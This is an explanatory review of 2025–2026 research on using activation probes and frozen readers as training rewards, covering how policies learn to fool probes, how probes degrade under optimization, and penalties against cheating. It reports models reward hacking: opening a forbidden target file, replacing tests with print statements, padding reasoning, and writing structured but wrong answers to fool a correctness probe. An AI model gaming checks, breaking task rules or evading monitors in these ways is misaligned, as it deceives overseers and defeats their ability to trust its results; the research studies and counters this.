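The 100% fall on GSM8K is from three padded answers in 500 to none. On MMLU-Redux the count fell from eight to four, and on ToolUse the confidence intervals overlap. Only LiveCodeBench shows a large and clear effect, from 35 padded answers to 10. The size of that effect depends on the cut-off, and at 0.2, the threshold used in training, the share of padded answers fell from 42% to 27%.

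These figures come from the probe that shaped the training, so Parekh and Goyal also used judges that weren't given its scores. GPT-4.1 rated 100 LiveCodeBench answers from each model, and the share rated faithful rose from 0.49 to 0.73. Another judge compared pairs of answers and rated the ordinary model's answer as more padded in 57% of LiveCodeBench pairs and 71% of GSM8K pairs. Since the probe had detected almost no padding on GSM8K, this judge and the probe can't be measuring quite the same thing.

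The policy might have learned only to avoid a surface cue. Of the ordinary model's padded programming answers, 72% started over under a heading such as "Approach" or "Explanation", and none of the ProFIL model's answers did. But when Parekh and Goyal made new forced-answer labels for the trained models' outputs, the probe still separated padded from unpadded answers with an AUROC of 1.000. This is evidence against the surface-cue explanation, though a perfect score is surprising for a probe that scored 0.928 before training, and this test may have been easier.

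The probe measures more than length. Parekh and Goyal trained another LiveCodeBench model with a small penalty for every character. The penalized model's reasoning was 8% shorter than the ordinary model's, compared with 4% for ProFIL, but the penalized model's padding rate rose to 0.374.

The filter's effect on accuracy is unclear. The paper's main table reports a gain on LiveCodeBench, from 0.30 to 0.37, but those are the best scores reached at any point in training, with randomly sampled answers. The final models solved 28 problems without the filter and 24 with it. With one training run per condition, a difference of four problems could be chance. The filter could plausibly reduce accuracy, though, because the ordinary model's padded answers were more often correct. About 33% of the most padded third were right, compared with about 9% of the least padded third. Much of the reward the filter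 removes therefore comes from problems the policy can solve.

### Does freezing the reader help?

Like Prasad and colleagues, Parekh and Goyal trained only against a frozen reader. In a later Goodfire paper, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared frozen and changing readers. They trained a Mistral model, and a Llama model with its refusals removed, to stop giving harmful answers. Their readout was a direction in activation space, the average activation on harmful answers minus the average on safe ones. One version took this direction from a frozen copy of the starting model. Another took it from the current policy and recomputed it after every update. Both used score-only training.

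The frozen and changing readers gave nearly equal results. Mistral's harmfulness on a set of jailbreak prompts fell from 0.70 to 0.01 with either reader. A harmfulness probe fitted before training had an AUROC of 0.87 on the original model and 0.84 on both trained ones. Llama's results were about as close, except that the frozen-reader version answered more safe questions (86% against 80%). Each setting had only one run of 50 updates, so this is weak evidence that the two versions are equal, but there is little sign that freezing the reader kept the probe accurate.

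Fel and colleagues then continued the frozen-reader runs to 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama. The old probe still worked and harmfulness stayed at 0.01. But the answers to harmful prompts had grown into moralizing monologues or strings of refusals that ran to the length limit, and the models answered only 40% and 58% of safe questions. The reader's scores were correct, since a string of refusals is harmless, but the reward left out usefulness, and freezing the reader does not change that.

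In another experiment, the frozen reader did score the text wrongly, and the changing reader was more reliable. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* compared two versions of its confidence reward, one computed from the fixed starting model and one from the current policy. Around step 100, the policy trained against the fixed model began to append a second, already solved problem to its answers. This raised the fixed model's confidence score while accuracy collapsed. The policy trained on its own confidence did not start doing this, and its training stayed stable.

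That stability has limits, because rewards of this kind usually fail later, as He and colleagues found for mathematics. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that, in programming, policies rewarded for their own certainty shortened their answers from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. Their self-certainty rose from 23.8 to between 30.6 and 36.2 over the same period. A policy trained on test results still wrote about 5,300 tokens, and its self-certainty hardly changed.

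A policy's activations also shift when the reward doesn't involve a probe. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe fitted to the starting model fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during training on a coding reward. New probes fitted during training fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the drop. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that activations can keep drifting under a probe penalty even when the penalized behaviour never occurs.

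### When a frozen reader falls behind

A frozen reader avoids this drift, but its knowledge doesn't update during training. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write practice problems for a second model, the solver. They counted a problem as useful if the solver got it right in one to three of eight attempts, since a model learns little from problems it always or never solves. Running the solver on every new problem is slow, so they fitted a probe to predict usefulness from the activations of a frozen copy of the problem-writer.

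The probe was weak, with a balanced accuracy of about 65% on programming puzzles, where guessing gives 50%. Even so, training on its score raised the share of useful puzzles for a 3-billion-parameter solver from 10.1% to 20.0%. A run that used the solver itself for the reward reached 14.0% and needed more than twice as many solver attempts.

But about 74% of the new puzzles were about sorting, whereas the most common topic before training had made up 32%. The reader scores each puzzle separately, so the thousandth sorting puzzle gets the same reward as the first. The solver never changed in this experiment, but in real use it would train on the puzzles and master sorting, and a frozen reader would keep rewarding sorting puzzles after they had stopped being useful.

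Wolf and colleagues tried to fix the narrowing in two ways. Rewarding the lower of two probes' scores reduced the share of puzzles on one topic only to 69%, and the share of useful puzzles fell to 17%. In a small test, they collected puzzles that the probe had wrongly scored as useful and trained an extra probe on them. This kept most of the gain without the narrowing, but it required new solver runs. Developers can also compromise between a frozen and a changing reader by reloading the reader from the policy at intervals during training.

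### Frozen readers that score images

A frozen reader can be unrelated to the policy. Wolf and colleagues' probe, which read a Qwen model's activations, also raised the share of a Mistral model's puzzles that were useful from 5.2% to 9.6%. Robotics researchers have extended this idea by using vision-language models, which process images and text, to judge whether a scene matches a described goal.

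An early example used CLIP, a pair of networks that convert images and sentences into vectors. CLIP's training gives an image and its caption vectors that point in similar directions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this similarity into a reward:

r = (g·s) / (‖g‖·‖s‖)

where g is the vector for a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" and s is the vector for the current camera image. The reward is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The concept of kneeling comes entirely from CLIP's earlier training, so nobody has to label examples of it for the robot.

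A simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses perfectly, including kneeling and the splits. It managed hands on hips in 64% of attempts and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the robot's round feet may have made one-legged standing impossible. The reward also depended on the graphics. Replacing the simulator's original textures with more realistic ones raised the success rate for kneeling from 36% to 91%. The robot learned to kneel with only the largest of four CLIP models. They left open how well such rewards hold up under heavy optimization.

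Newer systems score video, such as *TOPReward* (2026), which shows a model a clip and a statement that the robot has completed its task, then uses the log probability of the word "True" as the reward. Such judgments can be badly wrong. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a clip that Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gives the maximum score, even though the robot is still holding an object above the towel it should be placed on. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained only on a vision-language model's judgments collected high rewards on an assembly task without ever completing it.

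In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that is harder to notice. They trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with rewards from a frozen video-scoring model called Robometer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-drawer openings rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.6. On a physical robot, the share of wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer.

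Robometer's overall AUROC for telling successes from failures was 0.850, but its AUROC for telling successes from wrong-drawer failures was 0.539, close to chance. Wrong-drawer attempts made up only about a sixth of failures, so they barely affected the overall figure.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula behind Gans's three-output example. When the pressure is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 across all attempts. Both outcomes therefore became more common, while attempts that achieved nothing became less common.

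Developers can make this comparison before training by labelling a few hundred attempts from the starting policy. On a block-stacking task, Luo and colleagues correctly predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. In that arrangement, the share of wrong blocks stacked rose from 20% to 69%. They also found a fix for simulated training. Before scoring an attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place and rendered the images again. With this reward, wrong-drawer failures hardly increased.

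This kind of forecast is an advantage of frozen readers. With a changing reader, scores measured before training may no longer apply once the policy has changed.

### A proposed ranking of set-ups

A forum post of March 2026, *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, argues that the useful question is how much a method reduces bad behaviour for each bit of damage to the probe. In the comments, its author ranked four set-ups by this ratio, from worst to best:

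| Set-up | Evidence that it beats the row above |
|---|---|
| Gradients pass through the probe into the policy | – |
| The reward uses only the probe's score on the policy's own activations | Direct comparisons, including Fel and colleagues' |
| The reward uses the probe's score on a frozen copy | Mixed: nearly equal in Fel and colleagues' runs, worse in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* |
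| Beliefs and desires are separate, as in Steven Byrnes's proposal | None from language models |

The post's case for using only the score starts with an accurate probe. Suppose the policy cheats in 50 of 100 rollouts and the probe catches 45 of those 50. Of the 55 rollouts that pass, 50 are honest, so training mostly rewards honesty. But if training continues until the policy never produces anything the probe flags, cheating will have dropped from 50% to about 9% of rollouts, and the probe's detection rate will have dropped from 90% to zero, which a frozen copy doesn't prevent.

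One commenter objected that developers should also consider using the probe only to reject bad models, not to train them. Suppose a training run has a 50% chance of producing an aligned model, a 40% chance of producing a misaligned one that the probe would catch, and a 10% chance of producing one it would miss. If developers discard every model the probe catches and start again, they end up with an undetected misaligned model 0.1/0.6, or 17%, of the time. Training on the probe is then worthwhile only if it brings that risk below 17%. The post's author replied that a real model behaves well at some times and badly at others, so the important question is how training changes that mix within one model.

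## A correctness probe that reads well and fails as a reward

In a Stanford course project from June 2026, Yeung and Ramaswamy fitted one probe for correct arithmetic and compared using it to choose among finished answers with using it as the entire training reward. A program could check every answer exactly, so they could see when the probe's scores stopped matching the answers' actual correctness.

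### A puzzle with an exact check

The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) gives the example of making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. One solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Yeung and Ramaswamy's problems have three or four numbers, and the model must use each exactly once. Their verifier gives 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 0 for anything else.

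They started with a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, that another developer had fine-tuned on Countdown. Training it for 100 steps on the verifier's reward raised its accuracy from 29% to 55%. The training algorithm, RLOO, samples several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others.

The probe is linear and reads one middle layer at the token that ends the reasoning, just before the model writes its answer. On 406 problems outside the training set, it had an AUROC of 0.98 for the verifier-trained model and 0.90 for the earlier one, so ordinary reinforcement learning had made correctness easier to read. At random points in the reasoning, the AUROC was only 0.56.

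This kind of probe is unusually easy to build for Countdown because the prompt contains the target number, whereas most questions don't contain a number to check the answer against. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and found components that attend to the target when the model checks an attempt. Switching off as few as three of them stopped the model from recognizing a correct solution.

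Some of the 0.98 also comes from distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. Among answers to the same problem, the average AUROC was 0.93. That figure matters more for training, since RLOO compares answers to the same problem.

### Choosing among finished answers

The probe worked well for selecting answers. When the verifier-trained model wrote 16 answers to each problem and the probe picked one, accuracy rose by 12.1 points.

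| Use of the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (one answer per problem) | 54.9% |
| Pick the highest-scoring of 16 answers | 67.0% |
| Keep sampling until an answer scores 0.95, up to 16 | 67.5%, with 6.3 answers on average |
| Answer only when the score is above 0.86, about half the time | 98.0% |

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, picking from 16 answers gained 8.6 points.

Other researchers have had similar success with larger models. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a linear scorer that uses the hidden states from every layer. It computes a reward and a weight for each token, and the answer's score is the weighted average of the token rewards. Using it to pick the best of 16 answers per problem raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 47.2% to 59.4%. The best of seven full-sized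 reward models reached 53.0%, although one of the seven beat the linear scorer on easier school problems. Picking from 64 answers raised accuracy on MATH to 62.6%, so even that much selection did not over-optimize the scorer.

Selection is safer than reinforcement learning because it leaves the policy unchanged. If one output in 10,000 fools the probe, only about one in 600 batches of 16 will contain such an output. Reinforcement learning can make these outputs more common after finding just one.

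The qualities that make a good selector and a good reward also differ in theory. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model ranking every output correctly is always optimal for picking the best of several answers, but can be worse than a less accurate one for training a policy.

### The same probe as the only reward

In their next experiment, Yeung and Ramaswamy trained the policy using only the probe's score as the reward. They describe this as giving the policy "gradient access" to the probe, though no gradients passed through it. A reference copy of the model processed each output, and the probe then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They reloaded this copy from the policy's latest checkpoint each round, so the model supplying the probe's inputs changed during training.

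They ran this training for 100 steps starting from the verifier-trained model and for 100 steps starting from the earlier model. They recorded the verifier's scores but did not use them in the updates.

| Step | Verifier-trained start: probe | Verifier-trained start: verifier | Earlier start: probe | Earlier start: verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
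| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

The project labels the verifier columns "accuracy", but they seem to be average scores that include the 0.1 given for readable wrong answers. If every wrong answer earned that 0.1, final scores of 0.32 and 0.17 would mean the models solved about 25% and 7% of the problems. On held-out problems, their first answers were correct 23.6% and 7.3% of the time, so the collapse was worse than it looks in the table.

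Training on the probe's score also produced almost no real improvement early on. When training started from the verifier-trained model, the probe's score rose by 0.11 in the first 20 steps, while the verifier's rose by 0.01. The earlier model had plenty of room to improve, since the same number of steps on the verifier's reward had nearly doubled its accuracy. But the probe had been fitted to the verifier-trained model's outputs, and its scores for the earlier model's answers were too high from the start.

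The project tested one task and one training algorithm, with only one run from each starting point. Yeung and Ramaswamy did not repeat the reward runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so it is unknown whether solving the problems would have been easier for a larger model than fooling the probe.

### The style that earned the reward

When training started from the earlier model, every answer ended up following the same template. A typical answer began with "Let me analyze this step by step", listed numbered steps and then gave a wrong equation. When asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the model answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

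Yeung and Ramaswamy measured this style by counting seven kinds of marker, such as "therefore", numbered steps and phrases like "this works".

| | Verifier-trained model | After training on the probe, from the earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60.7% | 7.7% |
| Average number of markers | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Answers with at least three markers | 15% | 100% |
| Correlation between markers and correctness | 0.32 | 0.03 |

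Structured reasoning and correct answers tended to occur together in the verifier-trained model's outputs. The probe's training data therefore contained few examples that separated the two, and the policy could raise its probe score by learning to write structured reasoning without learning to do the arithmetic.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Yeung and Ramaswamy did not rewrite the answers in plain prose to see whether the probe's score fell, as Tiwari and colleagues did with their reward model. They also counted the markers for only one of the two runs. The policy that started from the verifier-trained model learned a different exploit, which was to ramble through many answers instead of giving one. Part of the higher score could also have come from shifts in the activations, because the model that the probe read changed during training. Scoring the final outputs with the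 original model would have shown how much the text alone contributed.

Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest fitting the probe to correct and incorrect solutions rewritten in the same neutral style. They did not test whether such a probe would stay accurate or be harder to exploit.

### Steering before and after training

To test whether the model used the probe's direction to produce correct answers, Yeung and Ramaswamy added that direction to the model's activations at the end of its reasoning and checked the answer it then wrote. For comparison, they added a random direction of the same length. That length is α times the activations' average length. They ran the test on about 100 partly finished solutions.

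| α | Before: probe direction | Before: random direction | After: probe direction | After: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.7% | 57.7% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% | 25.3% | 21.1% |
| 1 | 59.8% | 57.7% | 25.3% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 17.5% | 22.7% |

"Before" is the verifier-trained model, and "after" is the same model after further training on the probe's score. Before that training, the probe direction did no better overall than a random one. Afterwards, it did 8.3 points better than a random one at α = 1, and Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that the training gave the direction some control over the model's answers.

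They also tried a control direction from another probe, fitted at confident phrases such as "got it". This direction also predicts correctness, though less well (AUROC 0.70), and is nearly orthogonal to the one used for the reward. At α = 1 it did 1.5 points worse than a random direction, which suggests that any new effect was specific to the direction the policy had trained on.

But the effect is too small to be strong evidence. At α = 1, the probe direction raised accuracy by only 1.6 points over no steering. Most of its 8.3-point lead over the random direction came from the random direction lowering accuracy. Before training, a random direction had raised accuracy by 6.2 points, so swings of this size can occur by chance. The same trained model's accuracy without steering also varied between tests, from 23.7% in the main test to 27.8% in the control test.

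The result before training has better support. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on a version of Countdown that lets it abandon an attempt and go back. By the end of the model's reasoning, probes predicted whether its final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. But steering along the directions they found did not reliably improve its answers, even with a direction optimized for that purpose. In one of the better cases, steering corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 4 correct ones wrong.

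Lee and colleagues changed their model's verdict on an equation by adding a probe direction, but this did not correct the equation. The model would report that it had found a solution when it hadn't.

### Keeping the verifier in the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried gentler ways to use the probe during training. One was to multiply its score by the verifier's:

r = verifier × probe

A correct answer with a probe score of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6, while a wrong answer with a score of 0.99 gets at most 0.099. The policy can still increase its reward by making its correct answers resemble those the probe scores highly, but it can't use style to make up for a wrong answer.

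*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends the same principle. In its example, the reward added points for good reasoning habits to points for correctness, and it kept rising while accuracy fell. The guide's solution is to give the points for habits only when the answer is correct.

The earlier model did not collapse during 100 steps of training with the multiplied reward. On 500 held-out problems, its first answer was then correct 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% after training on the verifier alone. This gain was not statistically significant when Yeung and Ramaswamy counted only one answer per problem.

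The 0.1 for wrong answers leaves a small loophole. If all the answers to a problem are wrong, those with the highest probe scores still earn slightly more than the rest. RLOO only subtracts an average, so the difference stays small. Many other algorithms also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would make this small difference count as much as a large one. Giving every wrong answer 0 would close the loophole.

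In another design, the probe selected which answers the policy learned from, and the verifier supplied the rewards. The policy wrote eight answers per problem and trained on the four with the highest probe scores. This resembles Parekh and Goyal's filter for padded reasoning. It is useful here because wrong answers with high probe scores are likely to be selected, and the verifier's low rewards then make them less common.

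First-answer accuracy rose to 59.8%, again too small a gain to be significant. The average number of answers per output fell from 1.83 to 0.91, which Yeung and Ramaswamy interpret as the policy learning to commit early. An average of 0.91 means that at least 9% of outputs contained no answer. In related runs, the training program cut off every output after its first answer. If it did so here, the probe could not have selected directly for fewer answers.

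At a larger scale, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, also used internal signals only from outputs that a verifier had marked correct. They added a loss that makes the activations just before the answer more alike across correct solutions to the same problem. For Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks by 3.8 to 6.2 points. Gradients passed through the activations, but the loss contained no correctness probe for the policy to exploit.

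Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that results improve as the policy gets less gradient access to the probe. Their experiments support a narrower claim, that a policy can exploit the probe when its score is the whole reward, but did not when a verifier also judged the answers. The differences between the gentler designs are too small to rank them.

### Using the probe as a baseline

The least intrusive design leaves the verifier's reward unchanged and uses the probe only to estimate the policy's expected reward. Subtracting this estimate, called a baseline, makes the updates less noisy. If a policy solves a problem 90% of the time, a failure should change it much more than a success. With only two answers per problem, RLOO uses each answer's reward as the baseline for the other. That is a crude estimate of the 90% success rate, and a probe may give a better one.

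Such a baseline, like the average score that most algorithms subtract, leaves the average update unchanged as long as it is independent of the answer it applies to. Training therefore does not reward the policy for fooling the probe. Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for one but did not run the comparison.

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, tested the idea with a method called POISE. For each problem, the policy writes two answers. A linear probe takes the activations for the prompt and the end of the reasoning, along with measures of the model's uncertainty, and predicts the expected reward. Each answer's advantage is then

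A₁ = r₁ − b₂ and A₂ = r₂ − b₁

where r is the verifier's reward and b is the probe's prediction from that answer's activations. Choi and colleagues keep refitting the probe on recent outputs, using the reward of one answer as the label for the other. It therefore learns how likely the policy is to solve the problem, not whether a particular answer is right.

Swapping the predictions is essential. If a perfect correctness probe supplied the baseline for the same answer it had read, a correct answer would get 1 − 1 = 0 and a wrong one 0 − 0 = 0, so the policy would learn nothing. Choi and colleagues' probe was far from perfect, but using each answer's own prediction still cut the average score on seven mathematics contests from 50.1 to 40.7.

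They compared POISE with RLOO and with DAPO, a widely used algorithm that samples eight answers per problem. The scores are averages over 17 benchmarks, including code, logic and science:

| Model | RLOO | DAPO | POISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.4 | 56.8 | 58.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 49.9 |

The gains are modest, but the probe's accuracy stayed about the same throughout training, even though the policy supplying its inputs was changing. The probe kept receiving new labels, and training did not reward the policy for misleading it.

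Yeung and Ramaswamy argue that their safer designs matter most for tasks such as open-ended writing, where no program can check the result. But each design depends on a verifier for its reward, and POISE also needs one to refit its probe. Without a verifier, developers could still use a probe to choose among finished answers if they had some trustworthy labels to fit it.

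## Sending gradients through a probe, or only its score

Yeung and Ramaswamy's policy learned to fool a correctness probe even though no gradient passed through the probe. Passing gradients through the probe also lets a policy raise its score by changing its activations without changing its text. Several experiments have compared the two approaches. In most of them, passing gradients through the probe damaged it more, but the results differ on which approach improves behaviour more.

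### Toxic comments

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz used probes in both ways on Google's Gemma-3-1B. They had a version without alignment training reply to toxic comments from online discussions. A text classifier labelled the replies, and they fitted a linear probe to predict those labels from the model's activations, averaged over each reply.

Their first method was preference training. The starting model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. The reply with the lowest probe score became "chosen" and the one with the highest became "rejected". They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

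−log σ(β·log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β·log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

where π is the policy's probability for a reply, π₀ is the starting model's, and β was 0.1. This is the loss for training a reward model, with β·log(π/π₀) in place of the reward. The probe only ranks the replies, so no gradient passes through it.

The starting model's replies were toxic 23% of the time. After training, Wehner and Fritz tested held-out probes, which had played no part in the ranking, and probes refitted to the trained model:

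| What ranked the replies | Toxic replies | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of refit probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes, averaged | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The toxicity test used 100 prompts, so the classifier's lead over one probe was three replies. The classifier had an advantage because it also judged the final replies.

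Surprisingly, probes worked better on models trained with probe rankings. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training gives the model an incentive to keep the features that the probes detect. But the loss contains only the replies and their order, whichever tool ranked them, so it's hard to see where that incentive would come from. Noise could also explain the result, since they ran only one seed and the trained models produced few toxic replies to test the probes on. In the classifier run, a refit probe did worse than an older one when it should have done at least as well, which also suggests noise.

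This was a mild test of over-optimization because all the pairs came from the starting model, so the policy did not explore new ways to score well.

The second method put the probe inside the loss:

L + λ·p(toxic)

Here L is the ordinary language-modelling loss on 10,000 toxic comments, and p(toxic) is the probe's output on the activations for those comments. The probe's weights stay fixed while gradients pass through it into the network. The aim is for the network to learn from unfiltered text without picking up its tone.

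Training without the penalty raised toxicity from 22% to 38%. With the penalty, it reached 35% with either one probe or ten. The single training probe's AUROC was 0.942 after training with the penalty and 0.974 after training without it. Refit probes reached 0.973. In a separate test of ten probes, toxicity never fell below 32%, even with λ as high as 1,000.

The effect may be weak because the comments are fixed. The network can lower p(toxic) only by changing its activations for those comments, and these changes need not affect the replies it later writes. Wehner and Fritz believe that the penalty lowered the probe's scores for toxic and harmless text alike. Such a shift would barely change AUROC, but a developer who kept the old threshold would miss more toxic text.

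The two methods also used different data and different objectives, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the gradient.

### Harmful answers

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used a probe as the only training signal apart from a KL penalty. At each step, the model writes answers and the probe gives every token a score z, which is positive for harmful text. The loss for a token is max(0, 1 + z), so a token with z = 2 has a loss of 3 and a token with z = −1 has a loss of 0. Gradients pass through the probe into the model.

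When the probe's weights were fixed, the loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, as rated by another model. Refitting the probe after every update reduced harmfulness much further. Each refit used the same labelled answers, processed by the current model, so the probe could adjust to changes in how the model represented the concept. The refits didn't include new kinds of output.

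That may explain the odd final answers. At most 1% of responses to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. Many responses were broken text, and others misread the request. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the trained Llama model said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The method worked better for honesty. On a test of whether models lie under pressure, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several, and its answers stayed coherent.

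Fel and colleagues reran the harmfulness experiment, again with one run per setting, to compare it with their score-only training on a frozen reader. For each method, they selected the least harmful version of the model that kept 95% of its general abilities and still answered at least 80% of safe prompts:

| | Mistral, through the probe | Mistral, score only | Llama, through the probe | Llama, score only |
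|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness (about 0.70 at the start) | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Safe prompts answered | 98% | 80% | 90% | 86% |
| Original probe's AUROC (0.87 at the start) | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.85 |

Training on only the probe's score reduced harm more than sending gradients through the probe, but the resulting models refused more safe requests. Fel and colleagues tried many more settings for score-only training, which favours it in a comparison of best results, although it also did well at most reward strengths.

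The two methods in the table also use different readouts, so the gradient isn't the only difference between them. Two further tests address this. After 50 updates, the original probe's AUROC was still 0.84 to 0.86 when the probe supplied only a reward, but training through the same probe cut it to between 0.58 and 0.64, with or without refitting. Fel and colleagues also added a gradient through a probe on the policy's activations to a run whose loss had reached the policy only through its token probabilities. The original probe's AUROC dropped from 0.82 to 0.67 for Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 for Llama.

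After 400 updates with gradients sent through the probe, Mistral's original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually scored a harmful answer as less harmful than a safe one. The concept was still there, since refit probes reached 0.84 to 0.86.

A concept's representation can change substantially while the old probe remains useful. Under score-only training, the average difference between Mistral's activations for harmful and safe answers rotated by about 50°, while the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84. Suppose the difference changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1.2), a rotation of about 50°. A probe that reads only the first number still measures the same gap. Training through a probe, by contrast, directly targets the number that the probe reads.

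Training through the probe can also push activations out of the range where the loss applies. To keep training stable, Fel and colleagues ignored tokens whose activations were more than twice the usual length. Training eventually lengthened many activations past that limit, so a low loss no longer meant that the probe's scores were on target. By 1,000 updates, Mistral was answering a harmful prompt with a string of letters and commas.

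### Peeking at the answer

In their other comparison, Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the number puzzle Countdown. The model reads its numbers from a file and gets a range that contains the target. A second file holds the target, and the prompt forbids opening it. The target is always the lowest number in the range, so a policy that learns this can earn full reward without opening the second file. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of rollouts that opened the forbidden file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

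The penalized reward was

r′ = r − λ·s

where s is the rollout's highest readout score at any token, measured in standard deviations from the average of its group of 32. λ was at most 0.4. At that strength, a peeking rollout with r = 1 and s = 2 ends up with 0.2, while an honest one with r = 0.9 and s = −0.5 gets 1.1.

Fel and colleagues computed s from the policy with gradients, from the policy without gradients, and from a separate frozen model. All three versions nearly eliminated peeking, and honest solutions rose to 96–98% of rollouts, averaged over three seeds. Replacing the concept with a random direction had no effect. Removing the peeking rollouts from training, without a penalty, worked in only one of three seeds.

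Sending gradients through the original probe damaged it more than using only its score. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, fell from 0.98 to 0.57 with gradients and to between 0.87 and 0.90 without them. Refit probes reached 0.97 or more in every case. In this experiment, the gradients made the original probe unreliable but did not spoil the model's behaviour, which Fel and colleagues could check from the files it opened. Nanda expects such training to work when honest behaviour is easy to learn, as it was here.

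The habit also carried over to chess puzzles that came with a forbidden file containing the best move. The starting model opened the file in 30% of puzzles, the model from ordinary training in 99%, and the penalized models in at most 0.4%.

According to the paper's abstract, the original probe "remains largely reliable when no gradient flows through its score". That is a fair summary for harmfulness but a generous one for Countdown, where the probe's error rate rose from 2% to 10–13%. The test also ran the trained policy over old rollouts from the starting model, so it measures how far the activations drifted, not whether the probe would catch a new way of cheating. Fel and colleagues add that longer training can degrade the original probe even with a frozen reader.

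### Shortcuts in code

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, also did not send gradients through the readout, but they found their concept without any examples of cheating at code. They wrote pairs of sentences that contrasted an everyday shortcut, such as improving a score by closing support tickets without fixing the problem, with an honest alternative. They then averaged the difference in activations across 60 pairs to get a "shortcut" direction.

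The researchers then trained two small models on programming problems and let them edit the function that tested their code. At first the models rewrote the tests badly and still failed them. They went back to solving the problems, but most were too hard, so they returned to cheating and replaced the tests with print statements. The shortcut direction distinguished cheating rollouts from the rest with an AUROC of 0.97.

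In the better of two versions, the penalty is

r′ = r·(1 − α·σ(z)) if z > 0, and r′ = r otherwise

where z is the rollout's shortcut score in standard deviations above its group's average. Wu and Tang call this a discount, but at their setting of α = 2 it is closer to a filter. For any positive z, σ(z) is more than 0.5, so every rollout with an above-average score loses its whole reward or more. At z = 1, a reward of 3.5 becomes −1.6. With α = 1, a rollout just above the average keeps half its reward, and Phi-4-mini still cheated 84.0% of the time.

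| Training | Phi-4-mini cheats | Phi-4-mini solves | Llama-3.2-3B cheats | Llama-3.2-3B solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty from a Claude 4.5 Haiku judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Penalty from the shortcut score, α = 2 | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No access to the tests during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

*Steering RL Training* (ariaw, Engels and Nanda, 2025), an earlier comparison of such methods, counts a method as successful only if the trained model cheats no more, and performs no worse, than a model trained normally in an environment without the loophole. The shortcut penalty beats the judge but falls well short of this demanding standard on both models.

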